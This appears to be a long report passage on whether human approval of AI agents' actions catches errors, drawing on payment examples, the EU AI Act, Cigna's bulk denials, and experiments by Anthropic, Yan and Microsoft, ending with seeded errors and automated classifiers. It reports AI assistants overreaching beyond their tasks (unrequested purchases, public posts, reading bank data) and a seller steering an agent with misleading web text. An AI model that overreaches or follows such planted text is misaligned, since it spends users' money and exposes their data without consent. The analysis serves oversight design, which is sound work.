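The signature helps most in a dispute. If the agent buys three tickets, the mandate proves that it exceeded its authority. If she never gave a date and the agent buys two tickets for a Tuesday when she is abroad, the mandate proves that it stayed within her instructions, so she may have to bear the loss. A seller could also use misleading text on a web page to steer the agent towards its own overpriced tickets, and a purchase at $199 would still be valid.

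A mandate can also prevent an error if it is narrow and works only once. The payment company could issue one for each purchase order. The mandate for this order would allow a single payment of up to $20,000 to Harrow Supplies, and the first invoice would use it up. When the duplicate arrived under its new number, the agent would have no mandate left, and someone would have to ask why Harrow was requesting a second payment for the same goods. The software has to record that the mandate has been used, because the signature alone wouldn't prevent the agent from using it again.

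Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports on guidance that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in November on agents that consumers use for themselves. The FCA is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond giving information and initiate transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or invest at speed. Firms have to work out which of these activities need the FCA's authorisation, which a customer's signed mandate doesn't provide.

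### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

A wrong credit decision mainly harms the applicant, who has no part in the approval and usually doesn't see the file. The European Union's AI Act therefore classifies most AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. The category excludes systems that assess companies or detect financial fraud.

Article 14 concerns the design of the system, which is mainly the provider's responsibility. People must be able to oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to:

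- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it misbehaves
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

Article 26 requires a lender that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The lender must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, retain the logs it controls and tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by complying with existing governance rules in financial law.

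Neither article requires a person to approve each credit decision or a second reviewer to check a mortgage refusal. Article 14 requires dual authorisation only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. In those cases, two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. The restriction may therefore still apply when an employee makes the final decision but always follows the score.

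The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date for credit scoring to 2 December 2027, as the *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Lenders have until then to find out whether the people they assign can do what Article 14 envisages.

The value of human approval depends heavily on what the approver sees. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an agent that pulls an applicant's credit record, verifies income and fills in the loan application, pausing for approval before each write to the lender's systems. The approver sees which record will change, but may accept ten correct-looking entries one after another without considering whether the bank should make the loan.

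The Financial Stability Board's draft describes a regional bank that uses generative AI to extract figures from a small company's documents and draft the credit proposal. The AI Act's credit-scoring category doesn't cover business lending. Preparing a preliminary proposal used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes. The system extracts financial data with "over 80%" accuracy. If each figure had an 80% chance of being right and errors were independent, a proposal with ten figures would be free of errors only 11% of the time. The bank reports that in its tests the system did as well as manual review at finding inconsistencies and signs of fraud. Even so, an approver who reads the proposal without opening the company's accounts is also accepting the extracted figures unchecked.

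### Overseers and biased recommendations

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether human oversight corrects discrimination. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one designed to be fair.

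The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system, which discriminated, as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent that discrimination. With the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias, but their own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

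There is reason to expect a similar result at a real lender, although the stakes are higher than in an experiment and staff might be more careful or more hurried. Discrimination often can't be seen in a single file. Suppose a system approves 60% of men and 54% of women with the same finances. Every refusal may come with a plausible explanation, so a reviewer who reads them one by one has nothing to object to. An analyst who compares approval rates would need roughly 1,100 applications from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

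So the lender should look for bias before it approves the deployment, and keep comparing groups once the system is running. Individual review is better suited to errors visible in one applicant's file, such as someone else's debt or an income with a digit missing.

The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests that firms track when people override the AI and use those decisions to improve it. Given the experiment's results, a firm should first check whether the overrides were right. If they reflect the reviewers' prejudices, the firm would be training those prejudices into the system.

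### Signing denials in bulk at Cigna

The Financial Stability Board gives health insurance claims as an example of where a human might approve every decision, since accuracy may matter more than speed. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reported that the American insurer had such approval in name only.

Software checked whether each claim's test or treatment was on Cigna's list of those accepted for the diagnosis. If it wasn't, a company doctor signed off on the denial. Doctors could sign many denials at once without opening the patients' files, and a former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty took ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents that the reporters reviewed.

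Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process matches codes without using AI and speeds up payment for common, relatively inexpensive tests and treatments. It also said that nobody goes without care because of the review, since it takes place after treatment. The last point is fair, but a patient whose insurer refuses to pay may still receive the bill.

The value of the signature depends little on whether the software counts as AI. Many American states expect an insurer's doctor to examine a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds, and a doctor signed each of these denials. The doctors were qualified, and presumably authorized, to decide otherwise. But nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, and a doctor who tried to read each one would have worked far more slowly than her colleagues.

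A company looking for the same problem among its own reviewers should be careful about relying on approval rates. The Financial Stability Board suggests investigating people who consistently approve. In the running example, though, a clerk who made no mistakes would reject only two or three more payments a day than a clerk who read nothing, and a gap that small could easily be chance. The time each clerk spends and the records she opens would distinguish the two much sooner.

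## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Three sets of experiments published in 2026 tested how often people notice AI agents' mistakes. People caught from about one in seven to about three in five of them. At those rates, the payment company would stop between 7 and 30 wrong payments a month. Below, "approval" means approval of a single action unless otherwise stated.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

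Claude Code, a coding agent, can run commands on the user's computer, and in manual mode it asks permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how people respond to these requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval did no damage.

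Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier that checks each command before it runs blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier, and it published these figures to explain why it was making automatic checking the default. The testers also had no project of their own at stake, and a programmer who might lose a month's work has more reason to read the prompt than someone paid to spend an hour in a test environment. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect which testers saw the later prompts, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

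These objections are good reasons to doubt the exact figure, but they probably don't change the conclusion that reviewers miss most dangerous commands. Even if having a real project at stake doubled the catch rate, people would still miss almost three in four. The experiment doesn't show how much careful review could catch. Anthropic still recommends that users check the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, concedes that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

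### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

People did much better in Yan's user study, whose 113 participants lived in the United States and didn't work in software. Each supervised a consumer assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took 18 actions. Eleven served the goals the participant had been given, and seven, which Yan calls "overreach", went beyond them, for example by buying something nobody had requested.

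One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. For a second group of 44, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 people first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The group that decided every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, the group with the model blocked 53.9%, and the group with standing rules blocked 39.6% (97 of 245 actions). In the standing-rules group, the rules alone let little overreach through. Participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and they usually agreed when the assistant asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

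The table shows how many people approved four of the seven actions when asked.

| Action beyond the task | Asked about every action | Model screened first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100% |

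The last column overstates the difference because it leaves out people whose rule had already decided the case. For the bank data, only 23 of the 35 people were asked, and 15 approved. If the other 12 had been asked and had all refused, the approval rate would have been 43%, not far above the 35.3% in the first group. The same adjustment gives 54% for the lounge pass, so selection can't explain the whole difference.

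Nearly everyone approved the airport call, presumably because it was free and might be useful. Yan counted any action the task didn't require as overreach, but people can reasonably accept a favour they didn't ask for. Excluding the call, the first group blocked 67.6% of the overreach.

The simulated day took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or private data. Yan assigned people to the three groups at random at first, but put all later recruits in the group with standing rules. Among the 94 people assigned at random, the group with standing rules had only 16 people. It blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided every action, compared with 20 points in the full sample. The gap between the standing rules and the model's screening was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

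Participants in all three groups said they felt in control, including those who let most of the overreach through. A company that asks its reviewers whether they feel in control will therefore learn little about what they catch.

### A clearer interface, and the same misses

Reviewers may miss errors because the agent's record of its work is hard to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea at Microsoft Research with Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. Each of the three studies had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

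In the opening study, participants gave the agent several jobs and checked the results. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each design was tested on different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to the tasks.

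People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A reviewer could easily make the same mistake with the duplicate invoice in the running example, because every step the agent took was reasonable.

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface that linked the checklist to the full record, and compared it with the standard display. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could search the web. Half the answers were wrong. Participants judged 72.9% of answers correctly with the standard display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

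That small gain of two correct judgements came from participants rejecting fewer right answers, not from catching more errors. The published averages work out to 13 of the 24 wrong answers caught with each interface. When participants caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface instead of 271, although with so few cases the time saved could be chance. When they missed one, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6.

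Twelve people are too few to show whether the design works, and the results are compatible with anything from a moderate loss of accuracy to a large gain. Results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that interfaces can help, since volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when shown the relevant facts. The rise in confidence is still worrying for a company that relies on attestations, because a clerk who feels sure of a wrong payment has no reason to list an exception or ask a colleague.

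### Why 13.6% and 59.6% can both be right

Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of routine prompts. In Yan's study, 39% of the actions went beyond the task, so a participant who expected problems soon saw one.

People are more likely to miss a target simply because it is rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find objects such as tools in cluttered pictures. In one experiment, people missed 11% of the common targets, 25% of the rarer ones and 52% of the rarest. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have since found the same effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and have had trouble reducing it.

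People miss more targets when targets are rare because they decide sooner that nothing is there and look at fewer of the objects in front of them, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes. They also want more evidence before they report a target, so they raise fewer false alarms and find fewer real targets.

This higher standard of evidence means one person could produce both catch rates. Suppose a reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about each proposal and rejects it if her suspicion passes a threshold. Her suspicion averages 0 for sound proposals and 1.8 for wrong ones, and in each group it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

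| Threshold | Wrong proposals stopped | Sound proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.56 | About 60% | 5.9% |
| 2.9 | About 14% | 0.2% |

The top row matches the people in Yan's study who decided every action, since they also rejected 5.9% of the actions that the task required. The reviewer in the bottom row tells sound proposals from wrong ones equally well, but needs to be more suspicious before she rejects one. Nobody measured the testers' thresholds, so this only illustrates how the two results could be consistent.

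In the running example, the clerk stops 30 wrong payments a month at the lower threshold and rejects about 590 sound ones. At the higher threshold, she stops 7 and rejects about 19. If each wrong rejection costs the company $50 and each wrong payment costs it $20,000, moving to the higher threshold saves about $29,000 a month in wrong rejections but loses $460,000 in wrong payments. The clerk hears from the suppliers whose payments she held up but rarely learns about the wrong payments she let through, so she has good reason to raise her threshold even though this loses the company money.

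The rarity of each kind of error may matter more than the total number of errors. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a luggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If ten of the company's fifty wrong payments are duplicates, a clerk sees one duplicate in every thousand payments. Clerks probably also tend to stop looking for errors that almost never appear, but the 27% figure doesn't apply to them, because checking a payment differs from reading an X-ray image and a clerk can look up facts that a screener can't.

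But the rarity of errors can't be the only reason reviewers miss them. In Yan's second group, seven of the ten requests that reached a person were overreach, yet those people blocked a slightly smaller share of it than the group in which 39% of such requests were overreach. In the Microsoft experiment, half the answers were wrong, and participants caught only about half of the wrong ones. When errors are common, how many people catch seems to depend on whether they can recognise an error and whether they consider it one.

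The jobs were also different. Anthropic's testers were coding, and the prompts interrupted them. Yan's participants only had to decide, and they read plain descriptions such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", while the testers read computer commands.

#### Habituation

The testers' decline from catching 17% of the dangerous commands to catching 5% looks like habituation, in which people respond less and less to a signal they have met many times without consequence. But the testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session, so habituation can explain only a small part of the misses. Shorter shifts might keep clerks at the 17% rate, which would still be poor.

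Outside the laboratory, people can also turn off the permission prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. A clerk in accounts payable usually can't turn off the approval step, but she can approve requests without reading them.

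#### Automation bias

Automation bias, or relying too much on the machine, may help explain why the doctors missed so many errors in the draft replies to patients. A related problem is anchoring, where people are more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own. Approval gates create the conditions for anchoring because the reviewer always starts from the agent's proposal.

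Neither the Anthropic experiment nor Yan's can show how much automation bias contributed, because neither included a group that judged the same proposals believing a person had written them.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem gets worse with time, because people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to oversee it. The position paper draws on decades of research on automation, including the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's observation in 1983 that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. At the payment company, a clerk who spent ten years matching invoices by hand knows what an odd one looks like, but her replacement may be less able to spot one if she has only ever approved an agent's work.

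The argument is plausible, but it rests largely on findings from other kinds of work, such as flying aircraft and writing essays with AI. Only a study that followed the same reviewers over months or years could show how quickly their catch rate falls.

### What a second reviewer adds

At a catch rate of 13.6%, the company's reviewers stop about 7 of the 50 wrong payments, and the other 43 cost it $864,000 a month. Dual authorisation should improve on this. If two reviewers with catch rates *a* and *b* work independently, together they stop

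1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

of the wrong payments. With both at 13.6%, that is 25.3%, or about 13 of the 50. The second reviewer adds fewer than the first because some of the payments she would have stopped are already gone.

The formula holds only if a payment that one reviewer missed is no harder than the others for the second reviewer to catch. Suppose only ten of the fifty wrong payments show any sign of the error on the screen, and each reviewer stops 68% of those ten. Each reviewer still stops about 7 payments, but together they stop about 9. Adding more reviewers cannot raise the total above ten unless the company shows them information that isn't on the screen.

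Anthropic's experiment provides some evidence that two reviewers tend to miss the same things, even when one is a person and the other a program. The testers stopped 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (14.6%), but only 6 of the 116 that it let through (5.2%). The commands that the classifier missed were evidently harder for people to catch too. If the company's second reviewer stopped 5.2% of the payments that the first had missed, she would catch about two more a month, again bringing the total to nine.

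Under the earlier assumptions about time, delay and wrong rejections, each review costs about $4. A second review of all 10,000 payments would therefore cost $40,000 a month, as much as two wrong payments. A fully independent second reviewer would save nearly three times her cost, while one who tends to miss the same errors as the first would roughly break even.

#### Double-checking medicines in hospital

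Hospitals have used two-person checks for decades. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses carried out some form of complete check for more than 93% of them, but only 36 checks, or 1.0%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second, for example by saying "this is 5 millilitres, isn't it?" Researchers call this a primed check.

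Where the policy required double-checks, they made no clear difference to the odds of an error. The odds were 11% lower with a double-check, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every thousand doses.

The result was better when nurses could choose whether to double-check. They did so for 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy didn't require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses who asked for a check may have had a particular doubt, which would give their colleague something to look for. They may also have been more careful nurses anyway. The researchers only observed what happened, so they can't tell these explanations apart. They also saw just 36 independent checks, too few to show how well independent checking works.

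Reviewers can also check the right item and still miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses checked the incorrect step but did not recognise that it was wrong.

Other research on double-checking is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only thirteen studies, of very uneven quality. It concluded, according to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, that there isn't enough evidence to say that two people make fewer errors than one. An older comparison, described in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per thousand medicines with two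 nurses and 2.98 with one. The researchers doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically.

Results from visual search are also mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews experiments in which remedies, including having two people search together, failed to improve the detection of rare targets. But *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* mentions a laboratory version of mammogram reading in which a second reader reduced misses. The hospital study mostly tested a second person who already knew the answer she was supposed to find, so the evidence as a whole doesn't show that a second person is useless.

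Many payment approvals work the same way. The finance manager in the running example opens a file that contains the agent's explanation, the matching documents and the clerk's signature, and all three prime her before she checks the payment. Before Citibank's approver confirmed the Revlon payment, he had an email telling him where the principal was going.

A second signature can also make both reviewers less careful, since each can count on the other. Suppose a reviewer would catch 13.6% of wrong payments when working alone, but only 7% when a second person also signs. Even if the two work independently, together they stop 13.5% of the wrong payments, so the company pays for twice as many reviews without catching more errors.

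### Why an approval rate proves so little

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex. It adds that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Even a careful reviewer would approve those, so the inference is much weaker.

Let *p* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *r* the share of sound proposals that people reject. The approval rate is then

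1 − *p* × *c* − (1 − *p*) × *r*

An approval rate depends on three numbers: the share of commands that are bad, the share of bad commands that users stop, and the share of good commands that they reject. An observer can't work out any of these from the approval rate alone. If users never reject a good command, a 97% approval rate could mean that 3% of commands are bad and users stop all of them, or that 20% are bad and users stop only 15% of those.

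Changes in the approval rate over time are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in its earlier post. Since then, users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have started proposing fewer things they dislike.

The same problem arises when a manager compares two clerks. Suppose each handles 10,000 payments, 50 of them wrong, and rejects 60, for an approval rate of 99.4%. One clerk rejects all 50 wrong payments and ten sound ones, a catch rate of 100%. The other rejects 60 sound payments because they lack a cost-centre code, and approves every wrong one, a catch rate of zero.

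In the experiments, the researchers could measure a catch rate because they knew in advance which proposals were wrong. A company doesn't know this about the proposals in its ordinary queue. It can count the errors that suppliers or auditors find later, but a duplicate payment that nobody reports looks like a correct one in the company's records.

### When a reviewer makes a weak system acceptable

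Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring human reviewers can do harm if they catch few errors. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 laws or bills. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI systems. Washington State lets public agencies use facial recognition in some high-impact decisions if the decisions receive "meaningful human review".

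According to Green, policies that require human oversight assume that people can oversee algorithms, but most of the research suggests that they can't do so reliably. The requirement therefore gives little protection, yet it leads officials to approve flawed systems that they would have refused to let decide alone. When such a system makes a mistake, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who signed, much as Elish describes in her account of moral crumple zones.

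A weak review is still useful for a given agent, but it justifies only a very small reduction in the agent's accuracy. Suppose the payment company could either run its agent without review and lose 50 payments a month, or accept a less accurate agent because clerks will check its work. If the clerks catch 13.6% of wrong payments, the second option is worse once the less accurate agent makes more than about 58 a month, because about 50 of those 58 get through. If they catch 59.6%, the agent could make almost 124 before the company was worse off.

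Green proposes that a government agency first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency couldn't use the system without approval. Green doesn't want governments to ban algorithms, or to drop human oversight and leave decisions to software. At the payment company, the written explanation and evidence would belong in the deployment approval. The head of accounts payable couldn't list "a clerk checks every payment" as a safeguard without evidence of how many wrong payments the clerks stop.

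People do scrutinise some requests, which is a good reply to the more sweeping version of Green's claim. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In Yan's study, 27 of the 34 people who decided on every action refused to let the assistant post publicly about their trip.

Users can judge a plan more easily than a single command. They see the plan once, before the work starts, and it describes their own goal, which they know best. A command comes up during the work and may make sense only in light of the previous twenty.

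The 39% isn't a catch rate either, because users may reject a sound plan when they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, and nobody counted the flawed plans they accepted. Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

So Green's claim is too strong for occasional decisions that people understand and care about, but it fits long queues of similar requests fairly well. The company's clerks handle about 500 payments a day, so their work is much more like the permission prompts than the plans.

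## Ways to make review catch more

Raising the clerks' catch rate by one percentage point is worth $10,000 a month to the payment company, enough to pay for a good deal of redesign. Some of the designs below help people find errors, and others limit the loss from errors they miss. "Approval" means approval of a single action unless otherwise stated.

### Seeded errors

A company can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors of its own. A seeded error is a deliberately wrong proposal that someone places in the review queue, and that software blocks before it can take effect. At the payment company, the test would run like this:

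1. An auditor copies a genuine past payment and changes one thing. She might give a paid invoice a new number or swap two digits of the bank account.
2. The software puts the proposal in a clerk's queue, in the same format as the agent's own, and adds its number to a list that the clerk can't see.
3. The clerk accepts, rejects or edits it.
4. Before releasing any payment, the software checks the list and blocks every seeded proposal, whatever the clerk decided.
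5. The software scores the decision and tells the clerk that it was a test.

The company should test the block in step 4 before it plants any errors, because a planted payment that gets past the block is a real loss. Telling clerks immediately that a duplicate they caught was planted can save them an unnecessary call to the supplier. An edit should count as a catch only if it corrects the planted error. Otherwise a clerk could get credit for fixing a typo in the payment reference and releasing the money.

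Suppose the company seeds 50 errors in a month and the clerks stop 30, a catch rate of 60%. Fifty is a small sample, so the 95% interval is wide:

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50)

This gives a catch rate of roughly 46% to 74%. If the seeds resemble the real errors, between $260,000 and $540,000 in errors still gets past review each month. Using four times as many seeds would halve the width of the interval. At three minutes each, the 50 seeds take two and a half hours to review and cost about $150.

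The results are much less precise for any one clerk. Four clerks would see 12 or 13 seeds each, so each clerk's catch rate would have a margin of error of about 27 percentage points either way. A clerk who caught five of twelve may well be as good as one who caught nine, and a ranking based on one month's results would mostly reflect luck. Hsu and colleagues, who include seeded errors in their Profile, say that such tests need labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. Clerks who fear the tests also have a reason to warn each other which proposals are fake.

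Airports have run a similar test for many years. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun or a knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener learns afterwards that the object was a test and whether she missed it. Screeners can learn to recognise the fakes, especially if the library of images is small or the object looks pasted in. They then score well without getting better at finding weapons. The airport cannot easily compare these scores with how often screeners find real weapons, because nobody knows how many they miss.

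Laboratory evidence suggests that planted targets can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most failed. Short bursts of practice worked if targets were common during the practice and people were told after each picture whether they had been right. Afterwards they stayed more willing to report a target, even when targets were rare again and the feedback had stopped.

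Similar practice might lower the clerks' threshold for rejecting a payment. If four clerks each spend 20 minutes every morning reviewing old payments, half of them wrong, the practice takes about 27 hours a month and costs $1,600. It pays for itself if the catch rate rises by 0.2 percentage points. However, the experiments used pictures, and a clerk who is more willing to reject duplicates still won't find one if she never opens the payment history.

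The main weakness of seeded errors is that they include only mistakes the auditor thought of. She can add errors that suppliers and auditors found later, but not errors that nobody has found. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations.

### Testing whether human approval is real

Hsu and colleagues use the catch rate as part of their test of whether an agent counts as human-approved in practice. They look at:

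- how long reviewers take
- how often they edit and reject proposals
- whether the screen showed the affected resource and the consequence
- how well they decided in a sample of cases
- how many seeded errors they stopped

If the evidence points to reflexive acceptance, they move the agent up a tier of autonomy.

A clerk can easily produce some of this evidence without reviewing anything, by opening a payment and answering email for three minutes, or by making a trivial edit. The catch rate is harder to fake if clerks can't recognise the seeds.

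Moving up a tier changes what the company has to test. If people no longer check every action, the handover from agent to person becomes the weak point. Hsu and colleagues would then measure whether the agent asks for help in the right cases, how long a person takes to acknowledge the request and take control, what information that person receives, and what the agent does in the meantime. They add that an agent that acts without approval but has a well-tested way of stopping safely may be less dangerous than one that relies on an inattentive person. A company whose clerks fail the test can therefore improve the review, or stop relying on it and restrict the agent.

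There is no agreed pass mark. Hsu and colleagues say that the thresholds still need validation in the field and that the right minimum may differ between kinds of work. In the meantime, the deployment approval could state the measured rate instead of "human-approved". If the head of accounts payable signs a statement that clerks stop between 46% and 74% of seeded errors, she also accepts in writing that the rest get through.

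### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single permission requests, so review might catch more if people were asked for fewer, larger decisions. Each morning, the payment agent could submit one plan for the day's 500 payments, grouped by supplier and purchase order, with anything unusual at the top. A manager who would miss the second Harrow invoice among 500 separate requests might notice a line showing two payments against one order. The grouping probably helps more than reducing the number of clicks, because it puts the two invoices next to each other.

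The agent may still carry out a sound plan badly. For example, an agent told to "pay every invoice that matches an open order" can match an invoice to the wrong order. If each of twelve steps has a 99% chance of going right and the errors are independent, there is an 11% chance that at least one goes wrong.

The plan therefore has to be something that software can enforce, such as a list of payees, accounts, amounts and order numbers. The gate can compare each payment with the list and hold anything that isn't on it, which it couldn't do with a paragraph describing the agent's approach. The comparison finds only departures from the plan, so if the duplicate is on the list when the manager approves the list, the company pays the duplicate.

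The consequence screen that Hossain and colleagues tested is an alternative to approving plans. It shows the reviewer the combined effect of the whole workflow at the last point when she can still reject it. It looked most useful for long tasks. In twelve-step workflows, volunteers who saw the consequence approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests, compared with 20 of 60 for those who saw the same facts as a log in time order. They were also a little faster, with a median of 33 seconds against 39. Both screens took more effort than a plain prompt, with workload scores of 43 and 44, compared with 27 for the prompt.

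The consequence statement should come from a person or tool other than the agent. Hossain and colleagues use monitoring software that records the agent's actual operations and tracks which files came from which. If the agent builds a report from confidential invoice rows, the software keeps a record of that origin however often the agent copies or renames the file.

In a separate test without human reviewers, this software detected 89.2% of 120 violations of the user's instructions. When the researchers let it block actions on its own, the rate at which one agent's unsafe actions took effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. A reviewer would see the violations it missed, about 13 of the 120, with a summary that showed no sign of a problem. A reviewer who had learned to rely on the summary would find them hard to notice.

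### Working out the answer first

To reduce anchoring, the company could ask for the clerk's answer before showing her the agent's. She would see the Harrow invoice, the purchase order and the payment history, and enter the amount the company owes. After finding the earlier payment, she would enter zero, and the software would flag the difference from the agent's $20,000.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI tool, either recording a provisional answer before seeing the tool's findings or seeing the findings first. Those who recorded an answer first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also rated its advice as less useful and were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer first didn't make them slower.

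People seem to become attached to an answer once they have given it, which helps when the AI is wrong but does harm when it is right. That tradeoff suits the payment company, because a wrong payment costs it far more than a wrong rejection. But a doctor who overrules a correct diagnosis may do as much damage as one who accepts a wrong one.

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people choosing ingredients to replace in meals. One asked people for their own choice first, another made them wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and the third showed the suggestion only when they clicked for it. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when the suggestion and its explanation appeared straight away. But they gave the worst ratings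 to the designs that helped most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

A 30-second wait on each of 10,000 payments a month takes 83 hours and costs $5,000 at the clerks' rate of $60 an hour. It pays for itself if it stops one extra wrong payment every four months. Having clerks work out each payment from scratch, at five minutes each, takes 833 hours a month and costs $50,000. Stopping three extra wrong payments a month would cover that, but more than five full-time clerks would be repeating the agent's work, which might defeat the purpose of having an agent. It makes more sense to reserve this kind of review for first payments to a supplier, unusually large sums and accounts that have recently changed.

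The poor ratings matter because clerks who dislike a procedure work around it. A clerk who has to enter the amount owed can copy it from the invoice without opening the payment history, and her entry will then match the agent's. Seeded duplicates would show the company whether this was happening.

### Automated reviewers

Software can also do some of the reviewing. Auto mode in Claude Code replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. Anthropic has described how auto mode sorts the agent's actions.

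| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching, or anything covered by the user's own narrow rules | It goes ahead |
| Editing files inside the project | It goes ahead, because the user can review the change through version control |
| Anything else, such as shell commands and web requests | A classifier checks it first |

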